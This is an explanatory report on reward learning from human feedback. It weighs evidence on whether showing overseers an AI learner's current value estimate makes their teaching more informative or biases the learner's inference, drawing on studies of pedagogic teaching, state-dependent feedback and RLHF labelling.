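# Should overseers see an AI's current value estimate when they choose what to teach it?

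## What the teacher could be shown and why it might matter

Reward learning is a family of methods in which an AI system infers what people want from evidence they give it, such as demonstrations, ratings, choices between two options or corrections. Researchers developed it because it is very hard to write a correct objective for a machine by hand. They usually represent the objective as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions. One long-standing branch of the field, inverse reinforcement learning, uses demonstrations. Developers train today's chat assistants with another branch, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies mostly on ratings and comparisons.

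In this report, the learner is the system that infers a reward function, and the teacher is the person or model that supplies the evidence. The learner always holds a value estimate, which is its current belief about the teacher's reward function, either as one best guess or as probabilities over several candidates. The teacher usually cannot see this estimate. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* that people who teach robots by demonstration typically cannot see what the robot already knows or has learned so far. An engineer could reveal the estimate with a screen or a sentence of text, but it is less clear whether the engineer should, because a teacher who sees it may start to teach differently.

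### How a learner infers a reward function

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that most kinds of feedback fit one scheme. The learner treats each piece of feedback as a choice the teacher made from a set of options, computes how likely that choice would have been under each candidate reward function, and shifts its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

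Here $r$ is one candidate reward function and $c$ is the feedback the teacher gave. $P(r)$ is the probability the learner assigned to that candidate before the feedback, and $P(r \mid c)$ is the probability it assigns afterwards. The denominator adds up the same product over every candidate $r'$, so that the new probabilities sum to one. Most of the dispute over displays concerns $P(c \mid r)$, the learner's model of how likely a teacher with objective $r$ would be to give feedback $c$.

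The usual assumption is that better options are exponentially more likely:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

$C$ is the set of options open to the teacher, $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and $r(\psi(c))$ is the reward for that behaviour. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks at random, so the feedback carries no information. When $\beta$ is large, the teacher almost always picks the best option, so each choice rules out every reward function under which another option would have scored higher. Researchers call this model of the teacher's choices the Boltzmann model.

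Kinds of feedback differ only in their $C$ and $\psi$. In a comparison, $C$ contains the two behaviours on offer, while in a demonstration it contains everything the teacher could have done. When a person pushes a robot's arm, $C$ contains all the pushes they could have made, and $\psi$ turns each push into the resulting movement. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down becomes a choice between what the system did and what the person expected it to do. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same formula for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

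Two results support the exponential (Boltzmann) form, beyond its convenience. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the description that assumes the least about a person who settles for an option close to the best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises a proof by Skalse and Abate that inference which assumes a perfectly optimal teacher is not robust to any departure from that assumption, while the Boltzmann model is robust to quite a range of departures.

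### An assistant that misjudges a taste for brevity

In an invented example, an assistant is learning how much a user likes short answers, on a scale from 0 to 10. It considers three candidate values, 2, 6 and 9, and gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. Its mean estimate is therefore 7.7, while the true value is 6.

The assistant gives a short answer and the user rates it. A user whose taste is 2 would give a thumbs-up with probability 0.2, a user at 6 with probability 0.6, and a user at 9 with probability 0.9. (In the exponential formula, $\beta$ times the reward gap between the short answer and the expected one is about −1.4, 0.4 and 2.2 for these users.) If the user gives a thumbs-down, the learner multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the chance of a thumbs-down under that candidate, then divides each product by their sum, 0.23.

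| Taste for brevity | Belief before | Chance of a thumbs-down | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

The mean drops from 7.7 to about 5.5, much nearer the truth. But after this one rating, the learner's belief is split almost evenly among three candidates, and their probability-weighted average distance from the truth has only fallen from 2.5 to 2.3. If the user kept rating by taste alone, the learner would settle on 6 after many ratings, because only that candidate predicts a thumbs-up 60 percent of the time.

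### Literal and pedagogic teachers

That proviso depends on an unstated assumption about why the user pressed the button. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish literal teachers, who act or judge by the objective alone, from pedagogic teachers, who choose feedback for its effect on the learner's belief.

In their example, a person shows a robot how to reach a goal. The robot knows that walking on pavement is always permitted and has to work out whether walking on grass is too. If grass is forbidden, both kinds of teacher take the pavement. If grass is permitted, a literal teacher has no reason to prefer either route and takes each half the time. A pedagogic teacher walks on the grass, because only that route shows the robot that grass is permitted.

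Now suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is permitted and sees someone take the pavement. A literal learner, one that interprets all feedback as coming from a literal teacher, assumes that people take the pavement half the time if grass is permitted and always if it is forbidden. It therefore puts the chance that grass is permitted at one third. A teacher-aware learner, which Milli and Dragan call pedagogic and other authors call pragmatic, interprets feedback as chosen to inform it. It assumes the teacher would have walked on the grass if that were permitted, so it concludes that grass is forbidden.

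Each learner does well with the kind of teacher it assumes. A literal learner infers too little from a pedagogic teacher, and a teacher-aware learner infers too much from a literal one. Milli and Dragan prove that the second mismatch never does better than the first.

Real teachers presumably fall somewhere between a coin toss and a guaranteed walk on the grass. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), the posted version of a 2016 conference paper by Mark Ho and colleagues, gives a formula with a dial for this:

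$$P_{\text{show}}(c \mid r) = \frac{P_{\text{lit}}(r \mid c)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{c'} P_{\text{lit}}(r \mid c')^{\alpha}}$$

$P_{\text{lit}}(r \mid c)$ is the probability that a literal learner would assign to the true reward function $r$ after seeing demonstration $c$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favours demonstrations that convey $r$. When walking on the grass is permitted, the teacher does so three times in four if $\alpha = 1$ and nine times in ten if $\alpha = 2$. As $\alpha$ grows, the teacher approaches Milli and Dragan's, who always walks on the grass. In two experiments by Ho and colleagues, people who taught by demonstration matched the model's qualitative predictions.

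A display could matter because $P_{\text{lit}}(r \mid c)$ depends on what the learner believed before the demonstration. Suppose the robot were already 99 percent sure that grass is fine. Either route would then leave it nearly certain, so the $\alpha = 1$ teacher would have almost no reason to prefer the grass, and the share of grass walks would fall from 75 percent to about 50.5 percent. The teacher's objective is the same in both cases, but its feedback is state-dependent, so it has to know the learner's belief to teach well. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, have the learner report back because pedagogical teaching requires tracking the learner's beliefs throughout the interaction, which people may be unable to do unaided. The literal teacher's formula has no term for the learner's belief, so a display should leave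 that teacher's feedback unchanged unless it sways the teacher's own view of what is good.

### Forms a display can take

A display is whatever the teacher sees of the value estimate. The most direct display shows the reward function itself as a list of features and their weights. Sanneman and Shah doubt that this always helps. The list may be too long to keep in mind, the features may mean nothing to a person, and someone who understands every weight may still be unable to predict what the system will do. A designer can shorten the list to the most important features or merge several features into one broader concept.

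The learner can instead convey its estimate through behaviour, by acting out what it currently takes to be the best course, or the worst, or by showing clips of the moments where a wrong move would matter most. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* that many teachers already get this sort of information without anyone having designed a display. A person who corrects a robot sees it move differently afterwards, and a person who answers its questions can guess from them what it is unsure about. They call this implicit communication, and contrast it with explicit signals such as sentences, waypoints in augmented reality or a wristband that vibrates when the robot is confident.

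Huang and colleagues chose to show the teacher something narrower, a prediction of the teacher's next action. Their robot learns which objects belong in which bins. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot averages over its whole belief to find the bin the teacher will most probably choose, and looks at that bin. The robot can also signal its confidence through the speed of this movement, moving more slowly when it is less certain.

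A learner can use words both to report its belief and to correct the teacher's picture of that belief. In the card-sorting task in *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), the learner comments on one part of the rule at a time, opening with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how concentrated its belief is. When the teacher seems to have the wrong idea of what the learner knows, the learner also says what the teacher appears to be teaching and what remains possible. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) replaces sentences with pairs of table settings, one marked as preferred. The learner can pick the pair that best summarises its own belief or the pair that best corrects the teacher's picture of that belief. These can be different pairs, so a designer has to decide what a display is for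 as well as what it looks like.

Some consumer products now also show users what they have inferred about them. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (December 2025) announced a page that lists the topics Instagram has inferred a user likes and lets the user ask for more or less of each. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a summary of what ChatGPT has gathered about a user's preferences and circumstances, which the user can correct. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary is high-level and may omit details.

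Every form omits something. Here is what the user in the brevity example might see before the thumbs-down:

| Form | What the user sees | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weight | Brevity: 7.7 out of 10 | 7.7 is an average, and the learner gives that exact value no probability |
| Predicted next action | Expected rating for this short answer: thumbs-up | The learner puts the chance at 77 percent |
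| Explanation | "You like short answers" | How short, and how sure the learner is |
| Sample behaviour | A two-sentence draft | What the learner would write under the other candidates |
| Confidence level | 70 percent sure that the taste is 9 | How the other 30 percent divides between 2 and 6 |

### Informative feedback and biased feedback

A display can affect how informative feedback is and whether it is biased. Feedback is more informative if the learner's error falls more with each message. It is biased if it leads the learner to a wrong estimate that more feedback of the same kind does not correct.

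Researchers often measure how informative feedback is by how much it narrows the possibilities. Larian and colleagues compute the volume of reward functions still consistent with all the teacher's feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest volume when there were five pieces of feedback of each type, because one demonstration implies many constraints, but comparisons did when feedback was unlimited. Narrowing the possibilities is not quite the same as getting closer to the truth, though. Mirenzi and Admoni write the gain from one message as a product of two factors. The first depends on how much of the belief the message eliminates, measured in bits (one bit for a half, two bits for three quarters). The second, which they call aim, is positive if the eliminated part was further from the truth than the belief as a whole. A truthful message can have negative aim. A message can also bring the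 belief closer to the truth without narrowing it, as the thumbs-down in the brevity example did when it left the assistant less certain but less wrong.

Bias comes from a lasting mismatch between how the teacher chooses feedback and how the learner assumes the teacher chooses it. Poorly aimed feedback in one round doesn't necessarily cause bias, because later rounds can correct the error. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives an example in which a shop stocks two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If the shopper keeps overlooking the cheaper pack, each further trip strengthens the robot's error. In the most extreme case, the learner moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

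The grass example shows the difference between slow learning and bias. Suppose grass is forbidden and a pedagogic teacher keeps to the pavement. The literal learner's probability that grass is permitted falls to one third, then one fifth, then one ninth, which is slower than it could be but towards the truth. Now suppose grass is permitted and a literal teacher happens to take the pavement. A learner that expects the teacher to always walk on permitted grass drops the probability to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again.

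The bias a mismatch causes depends partly on the mismatch's size. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the teacher. A display that barely alters how people choose feedback should therefore do little harm under those assumptions. A display that turns literal teachers into pedagogic ones changes the $P(c \mid r)$ that produces the feedback, but the learner keeps using the old one unless someone rewrites it. That display could then make feedback both more informative and more biased.

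There are three options. The first is to show the teacher the value estimate, because a teacher who can see the learner's mistake can aim feedback at it. The second is to hide the estimate, so that feedback depends only on the objective and a literal learner interprets it correctly. The third is to show the estimate only if the learner accounts for what the teacher saw when interpreting the feedback.

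## The case for showing: teachers guess badly what a learner believes

The argument for showing teachers the value estimate is that good teaching targets the errors a learner actually makes, but teachers cannot see those errors and often guess wrong about them. If teachers could see the estimate, they would not have to guess.

Sanneman and Shah apply this argument to reward learning. A person who understands the learner's gaps can teach it more efficiently, so the two improve faster as a team. In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) uses the title phrase for a two-way arrangement in which the person teaches the learner and the learner explains what it has inferred so far.

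### Why the best lesson depends on the learner

Psychologists have a formal account of good teaching, known as Bayesian pedagogy. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who picks an example $d$ to convey a hypothesis $h$, and a learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

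$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

In reward learning, $h$ would be a reward function and $d$ would be a demonstration or a rating. At $\alpha = 0$, the teacher picks at random among true examples. At $\alpha = 1$, the value Shafto and colleagues use throughout, the teacher picks each example with probability proportional to how strongly the learner would believe the truth after seeing it.

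The teacher's equation has the same form as the one by Ho and colleagues, but their learner was literal and this one is teacher-aware, so the teacher's and learner's equations depend on each other. To solve them, one starts with a teacher who picks true examples at random, works out what the learner would conclude and then what the teacher would choose, and repeats until nothing changes. In the grass example with $\alpha = 1$, the chance that the teacher walks on permitted grass rises from 1/2 to 3/4, then 5/6, then 7/8, and approaches 1. The solution is Milli and Dragan's pedagogic teacher.

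The teacher's choice depends on which hypotheses the learner considers and how likely it thinks each one is. Shafto and colleagues warn that always picking the single best example is ideal only if the teacher knows both of these things, and how the learner interprets examples, perfectly. They recommend spreading choices over several good examples to protect against a wrong guess about the learner. A teacher who could see the learner's beliefs would need less of this protection.

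Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about objectives in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They describe a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. They prove that the two can play optimally if the robot bases its choices only on the current state of the world and its belief about the reward function, and the human uses only those two things and the reward function itself.

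One of their examples involves office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, whichever looks better given its average estimate of $\theta$. Suppose that $\theta$ is really 0.52, and that the robot assumes people simply make whatever they like best. The right demonstration then depends on where the robot starts:

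| Robot's starting belief about θ | Human makes | Robot's new estimate | Robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Two paperclips | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 47.84 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | One of each | 0.50 | 50 of each | 51.00 |
| Between 0.45 and 0.55 | Two paperclips | 0.525 | 50 of each | 51.04 |
| Between 0.45 and 0.55 | One of each | 0.50 | 50 of each | 51.00 |

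If the robot knows nothing about $\theta$, the human should make one of each. This gives up 0.04 of immediate value, but it stops the robot from making 90 paperclips. If the robot already knows that the human is nearly indifferent, the human should make the two paperclips.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term "instructive demonstration" for a demonstration chosen for what it teaches. In a navigation task, an expert who heads straight for the best spot teaches the robot little beyond that spot's location. An instructive demonstration that visits both high-reward areas gives the robot a better estimate of the whole reward function.

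Both players in this game know the starting probabilities and see every action, so the human can calculate the robot's belief at any time and needs no display. Someone using a chat assistant knows neither its starting belief nor its rule for updating. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) makes the game more realistic by modelling the human on findings about how people decide and teach. But this human still has to keep track of what the robot believes, a task that Sanneman and Shah hope to make easier.

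A learner's capacity can matter as well as its belief. Ham, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Rational Teachers Should ‘Lie’ to Bounded Students*, extend Bayesian pedagogy to learners who can revise their beliefs only so far. Their teacher chooses examples to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C(d,h)] + I(d;h)$$

where $C$ is the cost of the mistakes the learner is left with, $I$ measures how far the examples make the learner revise its beliefs, and $\lambda$ is large for a learner with plenty of capacity. They simulated geometry lessons in which wrongly believing that space is flat costs less than wrongly believing that it is curved. For a learner with little capacity, the best lesson was always that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, even when the subject was a curved geometry in which they always add up to more. For a learner with ample capacity, only true statements were optimal.

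These simulations involved no human teachers or learners. If they are right, two learners with identical beliefs can need different examples, so a teacher would need to see more than the value estimate. They are also a reason to be cautious about state-dependent feedback, because a learner that took the simplified lesson literally would form a false belief.

### Where teachers guess well

A display would add little if people could always work out what a learner believes, and in some tasks they come close. Shafto and colleagues showed 18 undergraduates rectangles on a square board and asked them to click on points that would help a learner work out where each rectangle was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. When a teacher has two points to place, their model predicts that inside points will go in opposite corners and outside points will go just beyond the edge. The students'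 choices closely matched this prediction. After an adjustment for area, 87 percent of inside points were in the corners, and 97 percent of outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle.

As expected, learners who believed that a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not. The experiment shows that teachers' and learners' choices each fit the model. But no participant learned from another participant's points, so it did not test how well these teachers would have taught these learners.

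Teachers had little chance to misjudge what the learner believed in this task. Every possible answer was a rectangle, the learner had no reason to expect one rectangle over another, and the teacher knew both facts.

People sometimes teach better than the pedagogy model. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked 151 people to teach three short bead patterns by making a single ten-bead necklace containing all three. The teachers made simpler necklaces than chance would produce, which left fewer wrong ways to divide a necklace into patterns. In a second experiment with 295 learners, people learned better from the human-made necklaces than from those the model generated.

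The model may have left out a habit that the teachers shared with their learners. The model fitted the teachers' choices best once the researchers added a tendency to arrange the patterns from left to right, as if teachers expected learners to read a necklace like a line of text. People can rely on such habits when they teach each other, often without noticing, but an AI may not share them.

### Where teachers guess badly

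In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) made the learner's hypotheses only slightly less obvious, and teaching got much worse. Their task used pictures of a machine that lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it, regardless of the other three blocks. The researchers told 20 teachers this rule and asked each for 3 to 20 examples that would teach it to someone who knew nothing about the machine. The teachers gave 8.2 examples on average. Their mean confidence that a learner would get the rule was 6.05 out of 7, and none rated it below 5.

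Ten learners then studied each teacher's examples and predicted what the machine would do with each of the 31 possible block combinations. Only half of the 200 learners made one mistake or none. The other half got 70.6 percent of the predictions right. Aboody and colleagues take this as a sign of partial learning, because it is well above the 50 percent that guessing would give. But a learner who answered "off" every time would have scored 74 percent, because only 8 of the 31 combinations include both B and E.

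The learners' explanations show that 42 of them understood that some combination of blocks mattered but didn't know which one. Another 45 were looking for the wrong kind of rule. Some thought that the distance between the blocks mattered, or that the blocks had to spell an English word.

The teachers might have chosen poor examples, or good examples for a learner unlike the real ones. To find out which, Aboody and colleagues gave the examples to a simulated Bayesian learner and varied the set of rules it considered. With only simple rules, such as "B", "B and E" or "B or E", the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers raised the probability of the right rule above 95 percent. With 120 rules, including mixtures such as "B, plus either C or E", the examples from only 5 teachers did. So most teachers had chosen informative examples, but too few to rule out all the other rules a learner might reasonably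 consider.

Whether the simulated learner was teacher-aware mattered much less. A version that treated the examples as randomly chosen facts succeeded for 13 teachers instead of 15 with the simple rules, and for 2 instead of 5 with the larger set.

In a second experiment, 200 new people saw two other machines, each of which needed one or more particular blocks to run, and then studied the original teachers' examples. The examples worked better now that the learners' hypotheses were closer to what the teachers had imagined. The average score was 92 percent, compared with about 85 percent in the first experiment, and 75 percent of people described the rule correctly, up from 52 percent. Explanations of the wrong kind fell from 45 to 7, while the number of people who named the wrong combination barely changed.

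This is good evidence that the teachers had misjudged the learners, but weaker evidence for a display, because the researchers corrected the learners' expectations and never told the teachers what those expectations were. The simulation suggests that a useful display would have had to show the teacher which other rules were still plausible. Even with 120 rules to consider, the simulated learner never rated another rule above "B and E", but too many others still fitted the examples. A display of only its best guess could have looked right and led the teacher to stop too soon.

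### Assuming that the AI already agrees

Those teachers were guessing about other people. People guessing about an AI often assume that it sees things as they do. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", an image classifier would give a photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was wrong about two thirds of them.

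Without any explanation, 76 participants correctly predicted 85 percent of the classifier's right answers but only 33 percent of its mistakes. Someone who always recognised the image and assumed the classifier did too would have predicted all of the right answers and none of the mistakes. Yang and colleagues call this habit belief projection and found it particularly strong when the categories were familiar.

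The study is only indirect evidence about displays, because its participants were not teaching the classifier and the classifier was not learning anyone's values. If people project their values in the same way, they won't correct errors they don't expect an AI to make. In the brevity example, a user whose taste is 6 would assume the assistant's estimate is also about 6, when it is 7.7.

Yang and colleagues also found that explanations reduced projection, though people still missed more than half of the classifier's mistakes. Another 66 participants saw labelled example photographs, along with maps of the parts of each image that most influenced the classifier. They correctly predicted 44 percent of its mistakes, compared with 33 percent for participants without explanations, but were slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. Their overall accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 50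 percent for the other group.

A display that states the value estimate outright would leave less for the teacher to work out, but it can be tiring to use. In experiments on ways to explain reward functions, Sanneman found a trade-off between giving people direct, complete information and keeping their workload down. Explanations that grouped features into broader concepts were a promising compromise if the concepts suited the task and the user. A display therefore replaces the teacher's guess only if the teacher has the time and attention to understand it. Experiments that gave teachers a display test more directly whether it improves their teaching.

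### Testing the learner instead

Teachers can also find out what a learner believes by asking it questions and watching what it does. In two experiments with 312 adults, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024) found that teachers adjust their examples to learners' feedback, and that learners give more feedback when the examples don't fit what they already know. An AI should be easier to test than a pupil, since it doesn't get tired and an engineer can automate the questions. Testing also lets teachers observe what the learner does, which a display might misreport.

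But testing takes effort. Harootonian, Niv and colleagues point out in *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* that finding and correcting the gaps in a learner's knowledge is mentally demanding, and they study when people fall back on easier strategies. To find out which of 120 rules a learner favours, a teacher may need at least seven questions with two possible answers each, because six can distinguish only 64 possibilities. The answers go out of date as soon as the next lesson changes the learner's mind.

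Teachers can misjudge what a learner believes even after long, flexible questioning. Aboody and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Chi and colleagues in which college students tutored 13- and 14-year-olds about the circulation of the blood. The sessions lasted one and a half to two hours, and the tutors could ask whatever they liked. They still tended to overestimate how much their pupils knew and sometimes missed misconceptions.

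A test designed to be short may also tell a teacher little about what to teach next. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) looks for the smallest set of questions that can establish whether a robot's values match a person's, without working out the robot's exact reward function. This is useful for deciding whether to deploy a robot, but if the robot fails, its teacher still has to find out which of its values is wrong, and by how much.

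A learner can also pass a test while it is still very unsure. After the thumbs-down in the brevity example, an assistant that writes to its mean estimate will produce a draft close to what the user wants, and the user may well stop giving feedback. Yet the assistant gives the right value only a 35 percent probability, and a few more ratings could move its estimate a long way. The draft would look the same if the assistant were certain of its mean, so the user can't tell the difference without seeing the probabilities.

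## The case for not showing: feedback should depend only on the objective

Most reward learners treat each piece of feedback as evidence only about the objective. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues note that work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically assumes that preferences come from a person's hidden reward function. If a user gives a short answer a thumbs-down on Monday and another on Friday, a literal learner gives both ratings the same weight, even if its value estimate was far too high on Monday and about right on Friday.

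A teacher who reacts to the estimate breaks this assumption, and the learner then misreads the feedback. Suppose the user in the brevity example sees the estimate of 7.7 and presses thumbs-down because it is too high. A user whose taste is 2 and a user whose taste is 6 would both do this, so the press is no reason to favour 2 over 6. But the literal learner assumes that a user at 2 gives a thumbs-down with probability 0.8 and a user at 6 with probability 0.4, so each press doubles its odds of 2 against 6.

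A teacher who gives feedback without seeing the value estimate should not cause this error. Whether hiding the estimate is worthwhile depends on how strongly people react to a learner's state and how much damage that reaction does.

### The same step, praised or punished

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people's feedback changes with the learner's current behaviour (its "policy"). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, the workers set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and zero meant doing nothing.

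Before training began, the researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided the green but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. The dog then made three preprogrammed walks. In the first two it behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared ratings of the first step of that third walk, which was the same for everyone.

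| Dog's first two walks | Third walk by comparison | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Better | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | The same | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Worse | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

On average, participants rewarded the step if the dog had been bad and punished it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. The objective was the same for all three groups, so it cannot explain the difference. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less praise as training goes on, which might only mean that they get tired or bored. That cannot explain the difference here, because MacGlashan and colleagues compared everyone at the same point in the session.

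These participants saw sample walks and a one-word verdict on the dog's skill, which is one form a display can take, but they saw no numbers for the dog's own estimates. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the walks. It also can't show whether state-dependent feedback harms learning, because the dogs ignored the feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage function:

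$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total it can expect if it just follows its policy. An action's advantage is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the learner always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 1 and gets positive feedback. Once the learner has switched to the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −1 and gets negative feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still interprets the result this way and concludes that such feedback is mathematically distinct from a reward.

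The numbers only partly fit this account. When an alright dog takes its usual alright step, the step's advantage is zero because nothing is gained or lost, yet participants in that group gave mean feedback of −18.3, the lowest of the three groups. Perhaps people punish any step that falls short of the best unless it improves on what they have seen before. Either way, no fixed score for the step could describe the feedback from all three groups.

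MacGlashan and colleagues then tested learning algorithms on this kind of feedback in simulations. TAMER, an existing algorithm, treats each rating as a sample of a fixed score for the action and picks the action with the highest score. It learned a small grid task well when a simulated trainer rated each action by the task alone, but when the ratings followed the advantage function exactly, 29 percent of its runs failed to improve at all in 100 attempts.

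A test on a small wheeled robot running TAMER shows how this can happen. The trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. It then drove forward. One reward was less than TAMER had learned to predict for staying, so it lowered its score for staying to below its score for driving. A trainer who gives a smaller reward because the robot already knows the lesson can therefore undo it. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for state-dependent feedback that does not have this problem.

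More recent data support the same conclusion, but less firmly. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined ratings from 50 people who each watched an AI agent learn three games and scored it continuously for five or ten minutes per game. The same person often gave very different scores to similar-looking behaviour, especially in two of the games. Ji and Chen think that people's expectations rise, so they praise wandering about early on and criticise it later. However, their plots show how similar the clips were and how each one scored, but not when the person scored it, so lapses of attention could have produced much the same pattern.

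### When people know that an AI is learning from them

People may change their choices when they know only that an AI is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Participants responded to 24 proposals that offered them between $1 and $6, and received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round as a bonus. The researchers told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in each round as a reminder. The other 103 were told nothing about training.

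The trainers rejected offers of $3 or less more often, even though this cost them money, while the two groups treated larger offers alike. In a second experiment, some participants trained an AI that only other people would face. They rejected low offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves, so hope of a better deal later does not seem to explain why trainers rejected more low offers.

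Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same pattern in five experiments. They also invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. People who had trained an AI the first time kept choosing as they had while training it. So if a display changes how people give feedback, removing it may not restore their earlier habits.

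These people may not have been thinking about the learner's belief at all, in which case they were not pedagogic teachers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had participants train an AI that would later respond to proposals, including in some cases the participants' own. To make the most money, participants should have accepted low offers, both for the immediate payment and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. They rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers conclude that they relied more on intuition than on calculation. Kool had given a similar caution in a 2024 WashU news article, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*: "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences."

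None of these experiments displayed a value estimate, and in the 2023 experiments the researchers did not say how the AI would learn. The experiments support the argument for hiding the estimate only in a general way, by showing that people choose differently when an AI is learning from their choices. They also count against that argument, because overseers would still know that an AI is learning, and that knowledge alone changed what people did.

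The change may not be a distortion, either. Someone might accept a $2 offer when nobody is learning from them and still sincerely want AI systems to propose fair splits. The choices they make while training an AI would mislead a learner trying to predict which offers they accept, but might be better evidence than their other choices for a learner trying to work out how it should behave.

### Preference labels as survey answers

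D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because developers choose respondents, ask them questions and combine the answers. They find that it falls short of established survey standards, including construct validity, which means that a question measures what it is supposed to measure. On this view, a thumbs-down is a survey answer, and whatever the screen shows around the button is part of the question. Showing the AI's current value estimate there could bias the feedback, as telling respondents the expected answer could bias a poll.

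Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a label can reasonably count as a measurement of someone's preference only if raters share an understanding of what they are rating, hold a view that is stable over time and across contexts, and use an interface that does not systematically distort that view. Showing raters the AI's current value estimate most obviously threatens the last condition. It could matter more when their views are unsettled, because people without a ready opinion tend to build one from whatever is salient at the moment, and an estimate next to the rating buttons would be salient. The estimate might pull their judgement towards itself, which psychologists call anchoring.

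Unsettled views seem common in the data developers use. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their analysis of two feedback datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These results show that the labels are fragile, but not that letting overseers see the AI's value estimate would change them.

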